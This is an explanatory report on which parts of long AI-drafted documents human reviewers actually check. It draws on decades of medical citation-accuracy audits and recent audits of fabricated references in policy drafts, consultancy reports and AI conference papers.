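# Which parts of long AI-written documents human reviewers actually check

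## What does it mean to check a long document, and why look at citations?

Companies, governments and researchers now use AI systems to draft policy papers, consultancy reports, literature reviews and other long documents. A person usually has to approve the draft before it goes out. That reviewer may well read every page, which takes an hour or two, but checking every statement against its source could take a week. So the reviewer checks only some of the statements, and any mistakes in the others go out under the reviewer's name.

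South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy in March 2026, and the government published the 86-page document, with 67 references, for public comment on 10 April. The South African news site TechCentral reported that journalists at News24 had found at least six references that an AI tool had almost certainly made up. Editors of three journals confirmed that their journals had never published the articles credited to them. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy on 26 April. In *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), the government's news service, SAnews, quoted the explanation he considered most plausible: "AI-generated citations were included without proper verification."

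People had read the drafts. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, quotes Malatsi saying that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards. But they had not scrutinised the reference list, as the minister admitted in the quote that Whitehead (2026) used as a headline, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. A small check would probably have found a false reference. If exactly six of the 67 references were false, someone who looked up ten at random had about a 64% chance of finding at least one.

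Large consultancies have had similar trouble. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), a health care report for a Canadian province cited several fake studies with real researchers' names attached. KPMG pulled a report that appeared to contain numerous AI hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact (The Irish Times, *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI*, 2026). In *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, published in November, Cawley (2026) covered an accusation involving as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. We can't tell from these stories how common the problem is, because reports whose references all exist don't make the news.

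### Reading and checking

Checking a claim means comparing it with something outside the sentence that states it, such as a source, a dataset, another table, or a fresh calculation. People can read carefully without checking anything, because when they read, they compare each sentence only with what they already know.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, describe a citation error reported in a 1985 audit by de Lacey and colleagues. A medical article referred to "42 patients", but the source it cited had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Nothing in the article's sentence looks wrong, so a reader could find the mistake only by opening the source.

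A *checkable claim* is a single statement, figure or reference that someone can compare with a source or recompute. "Sales rose 4% in 2025" is one, but "the outlook is encouraging" is too vague to test. A *region* is a part of a document that readers treat as a unit, such as the summary, the main text, the tables, the reference list or an appendix. A *low-salience region* is one that readers tend not to notice, usually a reference list, footnotes, an appendix or supplementary files. A region's *checking rate* is the share of its claims that the reviewer checks, and its *detection rate* is the share of its errors that the reviewer finds. An *escaped error* is one that remains after review.

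Detection rates are hard to measure in ordinary documents because nobody knows how many errors they contain. So experimenters add errors on purpose, which are called *planted errors*. If they plant ten and a reviewer reports three of them, the detection rate for those errors is 30%.

An *omission* is something the document should contain but doesn't, such as a side effect missing from a summary of a drug trial. An omission leaves no claim to check, so a reviewer could check every claim in the document and still miss it.

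### How many errors escape

Suppose a region contains *n* claims and a share *q* of them are wrong, which makes *n* × *q* errors. The reviewer checks a share *a* of the claims. When a check lands on a wrong claim, it exposes the error with probability *r*. The detection rate is then *a* × *r*, and what remains is

escaped errors = *n* × *q* × (1 − *a* × *r*)

The formula assumes that, within a region, the reviewer picks claims without regard to whether they are wrong. A reviewer who is good at spotting odd figures will do better than this. The formula also assumes that someone corrects every error the reviewer finds, and it doesn't count omissions. In practice, *r* can be well below 1, because a hurried reviewer may open the right source and skim past the relevant passage.

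In this example with invented numbers, an AI system drafts a report with 300 checkable claims. The reviewer checks nearly all of the claims in the summary, a fair part of those in the main text, some in the tables, and very few in the references or the appendix. For simplicity, every check works (*r* = 1).

| Region | Claims | Error rate | Expected errors | Checking rate | Checks | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
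|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 90% | 18 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Main text | 120 | 4% | 4.8 | 40% | 48 | 1.92 | 2.88 |
| Tables | 60 | 5% | 3.0 | 20% | 12 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| References | 60 | 10% | 6.0 | 5% | 3 | 0.30 | 5.70 |
| Appendix | 40 | 10% | 4.0 | 5% | 2 | 0.20 | 3.80 |
| Whole report | 300 | 6.1% | 18.2 | 28% | 83 | 3.38 | 14.82 |

The reviewer's 83 checks cover 28% of the claims but catch only about 3.4 of the 18.2 expected errors, or 19%, because most of the checks are in parts of the document where mistakes are rare. The references and the appendix contain a third of the claims and 64% of the missed errors, but the reviewer made only five checks there. Spreading the same 83 checks differently would catch more errors.

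The reviewer's habits explain only part of the 64%. The example gives the references and the appendix the highest error rate, so they hold 55% of the errors before review. If all five regions had the same error rate, with the total still at 18.2 errors, the two would start with 33% of the errors and end with 44% of the escaped ones. Neglect alone therefore concentrates the escaped errors somewhat, but the larger figure depends on the neglected regions also having higher error rates to begin with. Whether they do in real documents is an empirical question. The value of *r* affects the pattern less. At *r* = 0.7, the reviewer catches only 2.4 errors, and the references and appendix hold 61% of the rest.

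### Three ways for a reference to go wrong

A *citation error* is a mistake in the bibliographic details, such as a misspelled author's name or a reference to page 848 for an article that starts on page 884. Such an error is a nuisance, but the article exists and a patient reader will find it.

A *quotation error* is a claim that the cited source does not support, whether or not the writer used the source's exact words. The reference's bibliographic details can still be correct. Baethge and Jergas give another example from de Lacey and colleagues, in which writers stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome.

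In its guidance on generative AI, Stellenbosch University (2026) defines a *fabricated reference* as a source that does not exist. The South African policy included fabricated references to articles that the journals had never published.

Lin and Hung (2022), in *How to Reduce Errors and Improve Transparency by Using More Precise Citations*, use these words differently. They call the marker in the text a "citation" and keep "quotation" for word-for-word repetition, so their "citation errors" include what Baethge and Jergas call quotation errors. The difference is mostly in terminology. Lin and Hung consider an unsupported claim more serious than a misspelled name because it can badly mislead the reader.

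The three kinds of error also need different checks, and this affects *r*. Typing a title into a search engine takes seconds and will expose nearly every fabricated reference, including those that name a real researcher and look right at a glance. The same search won't catch quotation errors, because the reviewer has to open the source and find the relevant passage, which is slow when the citation points to a whole article. Lin and Hung propose adding a page or section number to each citation in the text for this reason, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether it reduces errors.

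In a quotation error, the false claim usually appears in the main text, which everyone reads, but readers can find the evidence only through the reference list, which few of them consult. A section can therefore be widely read and still contain many claims that nobody has checked.

### What peer reviewers are there to do

Peer review is academic publishing's formal version of the sign-off. A journal editor sends a manuscript to independent experts, who comment on it and usually recommend whether to publish it. The editor then decides. Reviewers have limited time and get little reward for this work.

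Peer reviewers also get little instruction about references. In *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2015) collected the tasks that journals and the research literature expect of reviewers, condensed them from 205 to 36, and had 203 experienced reviewers sort them by importance. Evaluating the appendices came 34th. Only two tasks were about references. Checking that all the important studies were cited came 29th, and checking the format of the references came last. None of the 36 was to check that a cited source supports the claim attached to it. A conscientious reviewer could read that duty into the general task of looking for errors and inconsistencies, which came 16th, and some journal may spell it out, since the original 205 tasks were narrower. But only 76 of the 171 journals in the sample had guidance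 for reviewers on their own or their publisher's website.

The peer reviewer's job is vaguely defined. *A scoping review on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers* began with 1,426 statements about what reviewers are for and still had 76 after merging duplicates. In *Journal editors' perspectives on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers*, Glonti, Boutron and colleagues (2019) interviewed 56 editors and reported a long list of expectations, some seemingly contradictory.

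Reviewers would not have time to check every reference. If each reference takes five minutes, checking 60 takes five hours, but about 81% of the reviewers whom Chauvin and colleagues surveyed spent four hours or less on an entire trial report. Baethge and Jergas more realistically ask for a *spot check*, in which the reviewer checks a chosen sample of claims.

### Why citations are a useful probe

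To find out what reviewers leave unchecked, it helps to look at a kind of claim that is common, that reviewers tend to skip, and that an outsider can still verify long afterwards. Citations come close to meeting all three criteria. Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 audits of medical publications, covering 32,074 quotations. In the audits that counted both quotations and references, authors used each reference 1.56 times on average. At that rate, a list of 60 references would be cited for more than 90 separate claims.

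The main reason to look at citations is that outsiders can check them. An auditor can verify a quotation using only the article and its source, which libraries keep for decades, while verifying a laboratory measurement would require the raw data and probably help from the people who took the measurement. The audits that Baethge and Jergas pooled cover quotations published from 1984 to 2022. Raters also agreed fairly well in their judgements. In the seven studies that measured agreement, the average kappa (a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance) was 0.73.

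An audit of a published article counts the errors that got past the authors, reviewers and editor, about one quotation in six by the pooled estimate. It does not show how many errors they removed before publication or how many references they opened. None of the 46 studies looked for claims that needed a source and had none. Most of the audited texts were research articles in medical journals, and consultancy reports or policy drafts may be reviewed very differently.

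A journal's reviewers can assume, sometimes too generously, that authors have at least seen the works they cite. With an AI-written draft, it is possible that no person has opened any of them. Nearly all of the audited articles predate this situation, and Baethge and Jergas suspect that their estimate may be "among the last largely unafflicted by AI". The audits are therefore a baseline for how much goes unchecked when people do the writing.

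## What have forty years of citation audits found?

As far as de Lacey, Record and Wade (1985), in *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals?*, knew, nobody had audited the quotations in medical journals before. They took the first 1984 issue of six journals, including the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and numbered every passage in which an author quoted, summarised or referred to someone else's work. They then picked 50 passages from each issue with random numbers. De Lacey or Record compared each passage with the original source, asking an expert when the material was too specialised. A passage was either precisely correct or contained an error of one of these grades:

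| Grade of error | What the article said | What the source said |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | "Nordic and European medical associations" | "Nordic and Common Market medical associations" |
| Slightly misleading | Eating less lowers blood pressure in most obese people with high blood pressure | The patients' diet was low in salt as well as energy |
| Seriously misleading | An editorial concludes that society can sometimes tame a dangerous drug, with cocaine as the case in point | The editorial firmly qualified that remark and did not conclude it about cocaine |

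A quotation can mislead even when its figures are right. One article reported that mortality from liver abscesses had fallen to 8% among patients who received antibiotics and adequate drainage. The source gave that figure only for patients with a single abscess. Among those with several abscesses who had the same treatment, 71% died.

Of the 300 quotations, 45 (15%) were wrong, and about four-fifths of those were misleading. The error rate ranged from 10% in the *Lancet* to 20% in the *British Medical Journal*, which published the audit. The auditors couldn't obtain the sources for 21 of the quotations but kept them in the total, so the true rate was probably a little higher.

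Later audits follow much the same steps, though most use only two grades, major and minor error. An error is major if the source fails to support the claim, is unrelated to it, or contradicts it. Minor errors are oversimplifications or small inaccuracies. Many auditors also have two people grade each quotation independently, because grading involves some judgement.

Eichorn and Yankauer (1987) drew 150 references at random from the May 1986 issues of three public health journals, and 15% had a major error, according to *Some Problems in References to the Literature* (Kraus, 1988). One article about people said their blood lead levels were below those usually associated with kidney failure, but cited a study of rats. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) describes a minor error from the same audit, in which an article said that vitamin A levels in the blood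 were unrelated to later cancer, but the source had looked only at breast cancer.

### Errors per reference or per quotation

De Lacey and colleagues sampled statements from the text, while Eichorn and Yankauer sampled entries from reference lists. The choice matters because one reference can be cited for several claims, as many as 13 in one case Mogull mentions.

Suppose an article cites 50 references for 80 claims, and 12 of those claims are wrong. Its quotation error rate is 12/80, or 15%. Many auditors would have divided the 12 errors by the 50 references and reported 24%. That figure doesn't measure how likely a given claim is to be wrong, and in principle it could exceed 100%.

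Published estimates disagree mostly because some divide errors by the number of references and others by the number of quotations. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 audits, most of which had divided by references, and found an error rate of 25.4%. Mogull pooled 15 audits and found 804 errors in 3,337 references, or 24.1 per 100. Four of those audits had counted both references and quotations, and they showed that each reference was used 1.66 times on average. Mogull applied that ratio to the audits that hadn't counted quotations, which gave a total of about 5,535 quotations and an error rate of 14.5%. Mogull also tried to exclude *secondary quotations*, in which an author cites a source, such as a review article, for a finding that came from another source. The 2015 estimate included them, and would have been 21.5% without them.

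When Baethge and Jergas updated their review in 2025, they made a similar correction, using an average of 1.56 quotations per reference. Applying the same correction to the 28 audits from 2015 lowered the old figure from 25.4% to 17.0%.

The correction may go too far. It works if the auditors examined every claim attached to a reference and counted each wrong one, but some recorded at most one error per reference. Of the ten audits in Mogull's analysis that lacked a count of quotations, four recorded only the most serious error for each reference, one recorded only the least serious, and one checked only the first quotation. The other four did not report their approach. If an auditor checks one claim per reference, the number of references is the right denominator, and multiplying it by 1.56 makes the error rate more than a third too low.

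The 2025 data fit this suspicion. Baethge and Jergas found an error rate of 21.5% in the 24 audits that needed no correction and 12.7% in the 22 that did. Undoing the correction would raise the 12.7% to roughly 20%, close to the rate in the other group. The two groups of audits may differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive. But Baethge and Jergas call their approach conservative, and the true rate in medical journals could be nearer to one in five than one in six.

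### The pooled estimate

Across all 46 audits, Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong:

| Type of error | Audits | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
| Secondary quotations | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

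The rows don't add up to the total because different sets of audits reported each type. At these rates, an article that cites 60 references for 94 claims would contain about 16 wrong quotations, including seven or eight major errors.

The confidence interval shows how uncertain the average is, and the prediction interval shows where the result of one more audit would probably fall. The average is fairly well established, but it's a poor guide to the rate in any particular journal. In Mogull's recalculation, the rates ranged from 4.1% in an audit of psychiatry journals to 34.2% in one of orthopaedic journals. A second orthopaedic audit found only 17.9%. Two journals appeared in both orthopaedic audits and had similar rates in each (22.8% and 20.0% for one, 15.8% and 16.2% for the other), so the difference between the audits may come largely from which other journals the auditors chose.

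Some of the spread also comes from disagreement between graders. The average kappa was 0.73, but Jergas and Baethge found one audit that reported agreement on minor errors separately, and there it was only 0.26. Two careful people can disagree about whether a simplification counts as a mistake. They probably agree more often on major errors, such as citing a study of rats as if it were about people, so the 8.0% figure for major errors is the safer one.

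Baethge and Jergas found no trend in the error rate over time, but their confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 17% to about 13% over a decade, or a rise to about 20%. Four decades of published warnings have produced no improvement large enough for them to detect.

The audits also found no easy way to predict which articles have more errors. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite a journal, had slightly lower error rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Surgical and non-surgical journals had similar overall rates. Fourteen audits found no association between quotation errors and the number of references, and two found an association. A reviewer therefore can't safely skip checking an article's quotations just because it comes from a famous journal or has a short reference list.

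### Outside medicine

Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and found a 25% error rate. The sample came from five prestigious journals, including *Science* and *Nature*. According to Times Higher Education, the total breaks down as follows:

- For 8.5% of the citations, the source did not support the claim.
- A further 3.6% had a minor error, but the source supported the general point.
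- The remaining 12.9% were attached to claims that no outside source could possibly have supported.

Cumberledge gave the example of a one-sentence methods section in which the authors said they had used the same methods as an earlier paper. Readers can't tell from the earlier paper whether the new authors followed every step or changed a crucial one.

It's debatable whether such claims belong in an error rate. Leaving them out of the sample gives a rate of about 14%, close to the medical estimates. They are still a problem for reviewers, because they have references and look checkable, but opening the source won't settle whether they are true.

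Citations that stand in for a description of a method can be hard to follow. *Shortcut citations in the methods section* traced such citations from 15 articles. The researchers often found additional information, but they also found dead links, textbooks cited without a chapter or page, and sources that didn't describe the method adequately. In some cases they found no evidence that the cited source existed.

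This makes audits slow. Cumberledge told Times Higher Education that the checking took two months. One claim's only reference was to an old edition of a 1,000-page medical textbook. The auditors were able to substantiate the claim, but a peer reviewer with only an afternoon would probably have given up.

The same team later audited five leading history journals. The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate* reports that 24.27% of the citations did not substantiate the claims attached to them. *MyCites* reports that Todd and colleagues examined 306 ecology citations and found that 7.2% gave the claim no support. In another 11.1%, readers could interpret the cited article in more than one way, sometimes with the opposite meaning. These audits count different things as errors, so their totals aren't directly comparable, but the history and ecology results suggest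 that the problem isn't limited to medicine.

### Are the wrong quotations the unimportant ones?

Reviewers may check the quotations that an argument depends on and ignore background remarks, which would leave most of the surviving errors where they do little harm. We can't test this with the early audits. De Lacey and colleagues noted that a reference often concerned only a minor aspect of a paper, but they didn't record how much each error mattered.

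In *Importance, Errors, and Patterns of Quotations to Psychiatric Original Articles*, Baethge (2020) rated quotations for their accuracy and for their importance to the message of the citing paper. He started with 72 research articles from five German-language psychiatry journals and found 235 quotations in 109 papers that cited them within two calendar years.

About 40% of the quotations were wrong, 22% of them in a major way. The study doesn't establish why this is far above the pooled rate. Of all the quotations, 20% were of high importance and 76% of intermediate importance. Baethge and Jergas report almost the same split among the wrong ones, with 21% high, 74% intermediate and 5% negligible. About 20 of the 47 highly important quotations were wrong, close to the proportion in the whole sample. Importance did not predict accuracy in the statistical analysis either.

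In this sample, the errors were not concentrated in minor remarks. The sample is small and comes from one field, and Baethge calls the results exploratory and asks for independent replication. An important quotation can also be wrong without changing a paper's conclusion, for instance if another source supports the same point. Baethge and Jergas acknowledge little firm evidence about the consequences of quotation errors. But anyone who claims that reviewers already protect important quotations from error would need evidence, and the only direct test here suggests that they don't.

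### Mistakes in the reference list itself

De Lacey and colleagues also checked the bibliographic details of the references in their sample and found mistakes in 24%. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the lowest rate, 8%, and the *British Journal of Surgery* the highest, 46%. About a third of these errors prevented the auditors from identifying the source immediately. Kraus reports that only 3% of references in Eichorn and Yankauer's sample had an error that serious. Eichorn and Yankauer found that articles with longer reference lists had more citation errors per reference, and suggested that authors grow careless as the list gets longer.

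Some of these errors last a long time. De Lacey and colleagues retell the story of a Czech paper from 1887 whose title began "O uplavici", meaning "on dysentery". Someone preparing an abstract mistook the words for the author's name, and in 1910 an American indexer added a doctorate to it. "Uplavici O" stayed in the literature as an author for about 50 years.

Checking seems to reduce citation errors. *Giving Credit* (2017), a study of library science journals, reports that the error rate in the *Canadian Journal of Anaesthesia* fell from 48% to 22% between 1990 and 1994, probably because a new rule required authors to submit the first page of every work they cited. There was no control group, so something else may have contributed. The rule would do less to prevent quotation errors, because the passage that supports a claim is often on a later page.

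### How errors spread, and where they are

Kraus, an editor at the *Canadian Journal on Aging*, received a manuscript stating that drug-induced illnesses caused 41.3% of hospital admissions among patients aged 61 and over. He knew from earlier reading that this was much too high, so he looked up the reference. The cited work contained no such research and cited a paper by Lundin and colleagues, which relied on a study by Caranasos and colleagues. That study had recorded 1,910 admissions in that age group, 73 of them for adverse drug reactions, so the correct figure was 3.8%.

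Kraus worked out where the 41.3% had probably come from. Patients of all ages accounted for 177 admissions for drug reactions, and 73 is about 41% of 177. Lundin and colleagues had apparently calculated what share of the drug-reaction patients were elderly and reported it as the share of elderly patients who had drug reactions. Later authors repeated the number without checking the original table.

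A reviewer who had opened only the cited paper would have found the 41.3% there and might have approved it. Checking a claim against the source it cites therefore isn't always enough, and the 5.3% of quotations that cite a secondary source deserve more suspicion than a procedural lapse would. Kraus found the mistake because he already knew roughly what the answer should be, but a reviewer from another field would have had no reason to look for it.

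Few audits trace errors back through such chains. A recent study, *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework*, tries to find these chains automatically. It looks for papers that describe a source in much the same words as an earlier paper and share many of its references, which suggests that their authors relied on the earlier paper without crediting it. The study treats its results as suspected cases, not confirmed misconduct, and a borrowed description may still be accurate.

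The same study is unusual in reporting where in an article the cases occur. Of these, 6,023, or 49.1%, were in introductions. This doesn't establish that introductions are less reliable than other sections, because introductions tend to contain many citations. To compare sections, one would also need the number of citations in each.

The large reviews, by Mogull and by Baethge and Jergas, compare specialties and types of error but don't give separate rates for the introduction, methods, results and discussion. There is slightly more evidence about types of article. scriptorium's *Citation accuracy*, a guide to the research behind a citation-checking tool, cites a 2021 study by Pavlovic and colleagues in which review articles had higher rates of inaccuracy. If that holds more widely, the pooled rate could be too low for literature reviews, since most of the audits examined original research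 articles.

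## What do fabricated references reveal about checking?

A quick title search will usually expose a fabricated reference, so if one reaches print, probably nobody looked it up, including the authors. A published misquotation is harder to interpret, because the reviewers may have opened the source and overlooked the problem or never opened it. For fabricated references, *r* in the formula for escaped errors is close to 1, so the share that survive depends almost entirely on how often people check.

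A fabricated reference that survives review doesn't show that the reviewers looked up no references. Suppose a paper has 40 references, one of them fabricated, and three reviewers each look up ten at random. There is a 42% chance that none of them looks up the fabricated one. The reviewers may also never have seen it, because authors can add references when they revise their papers after acceptance. Searches are also becoming less reliable. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives an example of a nonexistent paper with its own entry in Google Scholar, which a reviewer who searched for the title would have found.

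### What the audits of computing papers found

The best-known case concerns NeurIPS, a leading AI conference where at least three reviewers read each submission. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues describe a scan of 4,841 papers from the 2025 conference. They work for GPTZero, which sells the software they used. The software searched the web and academic databases for each reference and flagged any it couldn't find or could only partly match. An employee then checked the flagged references by hand.

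GPTZero published 100 confirmed cases of fabricated references. Its web page lists 51 affected papers in one place and 53 in another, about 1.1% of the papers either way. The company has a commercial interest in finding fakes. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reported that ICLR, another large AI conference, had hired GPTZero to check its submissions. But the company published the text of all 100 references, so anyone can look them up.

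Academic teams have audited other computing papers. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covered eight AI and security conferences. The team's software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and 16 people took about a month to check the flagged ones. Sakai and colleagues examined three conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). They considered only references that mentioned such conferences or arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication, and they stopped checking a paper once they found one fake.

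In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) audited research on computing education and checked 464 suspicious references by hand. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used a program called RefChecker to scan accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. RefChecker follows up failed lookups with a web search.

| Audit | Papers | What counts as a fake or invalid reference | Papers affected |
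|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | No match, or only a partial match, with a real work | About 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 from 2020–2025 | Untraceable work, or a real one with a badly wrong title | 0.89% on average in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from 2024–2025 | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | 20 (0.28%) in 2024, 275 (2.59%) in 2025 |
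| Denny and colleagues | 5,225 from 2021 to early 2026 | Details that are verifiably invented | 14 papers with 30 fakes, all from 2025 and 2026 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers from four conferences | No such work, or a substantially wrong author list | In 2025, about 5% of NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had two or more |

The rates differ partly because researchers define fabricated references differently. Of the 30 fakes that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 had a real title but invented or incorrect details, and in every case some of the authors' names were wrong. Checking only for nonexistent titles would have missed those 17.

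The rates also depend on how carefully people check what the software flags. Just over half of the references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged were genuine, and Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fake in only a tenth of the papers their software flagged. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) looked at 939 references that software had failed to verify in AI survey papers. It attributed 78.5% of the failures to garbled text and only 5.1% to works that seemed not to exist.

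The 5% figure from Russinovich and colleagues may include some real references, since they describe their cases as likely fakes. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested RefChecker on 104 hand-verified references. It caught 32 of the 33 problematic ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Their test covered only three documents and used a broader definition of a problematic reference, so we can't infer the larger audit's false alarm rate from it. GPTZero's 1.1% is a minimum, because the company says it found hundreds of fakes and published 100.

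Xu and colleagues found that in the early 2020s, when few people were using AI to write papers, close to 1% of papers each year had an untraceable or badly garbled reference that reviewers hadn't caught. One wrong title for a real paper, on a method called AugMix, appeared in 16 papers, apparently because a conference website's "cite" button produced it. AI tools seem to have added many more false references, but reviewers were already missing them.

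### Why the estimates for medicine are so far apart

Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published a much larger audit in *The Lancet* in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, they scanned 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. For each reference with a DOI or a PubMed number, both permanent identifiers, their program compared the paper's description of the cited work with the official record. If the two didn't match, the program searched four databases for the work and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. The team put the program's precision at 91%, so about one in eleven of its detections was probably wrong.

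Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. One paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. The rate per paper was 57% higher in review articles, though that may only reflect their longer reference lists.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, put the number of fabricated references in 2025 alone at 146,932. They examined 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers: arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science and law). This wider coverage explains only some of the gap between their figure and that of Topaz and colleagues. For PubMed Central, Zhao, Wang and colleagues put the rate at 0.27% of references in August 2025. Papers in their sample had about 51 references each, so this works out to nearly 1,400 fabricated references per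 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of that year, less than a twenty-fifth as many.

Most of the difference probably comes from the methods, which Badalova and Mayr compare. Topaz and colleagues could check only references with an identifier, about 77% of the total. When an AI system invents a paper, it may well leave out the identifier, so the reference would not be checked. Zhao and colleagues searched for titles, so they could include references without identifiers.

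But Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of fakes instead of confirming each one. They measured the share of titles that had no match before AI writing tools became common, treated that share as ordinary error, and counted any later excess as fabricated. A reference to a real paper could also be counted as fabricated if an AI tool had reworded the title. Their total therefore applies to the whole collection and can't show whether any particular reference is fake.

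A third estimate suggests that the *Lancet* audit misses many fabricated references. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, describe an analysis by *Nature*'s journalists and Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker. The analysts screened just over 4,000 publications from 2025, in all subjects, and manually checked the 100 most suspicious. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, roughly seven times the *Lancet* rate for the same year, and checking more of the sample would probably have raised the figure. The rising trend in the *Lancet* audit is more trustworthy than the rates it reports, because the team used the same method throughout.

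### Did clever fakes fool the reviewers?

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted GPTZero's 100 NeurIPS cases into five types. Each reference got a main type and a secondary one:

| Type | Main | Secondary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | 1 | A journal article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" that the journal never published |
| Partly corrupted details | 27 | 3 | A real paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
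| Hijacked identifier | 4 | 29 | A working arXiv number that leads to a different paper |
| Placeholder | 2 | 4 | An author called "Firstname Lastname" |
| Plausible invented title | 1 | 63 | A title that suits a known researcher's field but matches none of his papers |

Ansari argues that reviewers missed these references because each combined several deceptive features. A hurried reviewer might check whether the title sounds right, the link works and the authors are familiar, and a fake with several such features could pass each check.

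The evidence for this explanation is weak. Ansari coded the references alone and gave every one of them a secondary type, so the finding that all 100 were "compound" follows from the procedure. The study also had no comparison group, and genuine references have plausible titles and familiar authors too. To show that these features helped the fakes survive, Ansari would need to find them less often among the fakes that reviewers caught, but had no data on those.

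A plausible title also wouldn't stop a search from exposing a fabricated reference. A hijacked identifier might fool a reviewer who clicked the link without reading the page, but Ansari coded only 33 of the 100 references as having one.

Some of the fakes were not plausible at all. Two listed "Firstname Lastname" as an author, and three had unfinished arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX". Those three were all in one paper, which had 13 fabricated references. If that paper's list had 60 entries and three reviewers had each looked up five at random, at least one of them would have had a 98% chance of finding a fake. It seems much more likely that none of the reviewers looked up any references.

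Reviewers' own accounts also suggest that most don't check references carefully. Xu and colleagues surveyed 30 reviewers, of whom seven said they checked the reference section carefully, 18 skimmed it and five didn't check it. Half had rarely or never clicked on a DOI link to see whether a paper existed. When asked what they looked for in references, 28 chose missing related work and only ten chose whether the papers exist. The survey was small, and reviewers may exaggerate their diligence, but Ansari also acknowledges that checking citations isn't a standard part of reviewing at elite conferences.

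Plausibility may still matter, because a reviewer might search for a reference that looks odd but have no reason to search for one that looks normal. If so, convincing fakes survive because reviewers check them less often, even though they would fail a check.

Ansari traced one fabricated reference to an early version of a preprint and suggested that an AI model had learned it there. The preprint appears to be an earlier version of the NeurIPS paper, since both titles include "NFL-BA" and near-field light bundle adjustment. The authors may instead have reused their own reference list. Later versions of the preprint corrected the reference, but the conference paper still had the fabricated one.

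### Do reviewers catch any of them?

Reviewers catch some fabricated references but miss others. According to ACL's statement on its 2026 conference, reviewers identified many nonexistent references, and the organisers rejected those submissions. Final checks then found more than 100 accepted papers that still cited nonexistent work. To calculate a detection rate, we would need confirmed counts for both submitted and accepted papers at the same venue, and none of these conferences seems to have published them. The figures for ICLR come close. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero flagged references in about 1,000 of its 2026 submissions, but the organisers declined to say how many they rejected for fabricated references.

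Sakai and colleagues roughly compare manuscripts submitted to these conferences with the papers that appeared there. Some authors let the organisers publish their submitted manuscripts, including about 16% in the round that led to ACL 2025. The software flagged 30.3% of those public manuscripts, compared with 17.7% of the conference papers. For EMNLP 2025, the figures were 24.3% and 18.8%. Review seems to filter out some of the suspicious papers, but most flags are false alarms, and the conference figures include workshop papers that went through a different process.

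Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. At most about 15% had disappeared, and the preprints' authors may have cut some of those for unrelated reasons.

Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in publications, which suggests that publishers catch a large proportion of them. This seems to contradict what Zhao and colleagues found, but they could both be right. Zhao and colleagues followed only papers that journals accepted, while rejecting a manuscript removes all of its fake references, even if nobody noticed them.

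arXiv moderators screen submissions but don't systematically audit references. In August 2025, the manuscripts they rejected had 4.5 times the fabrication rate of those they accepted. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references got through.

### How venues responded, and whether it matters

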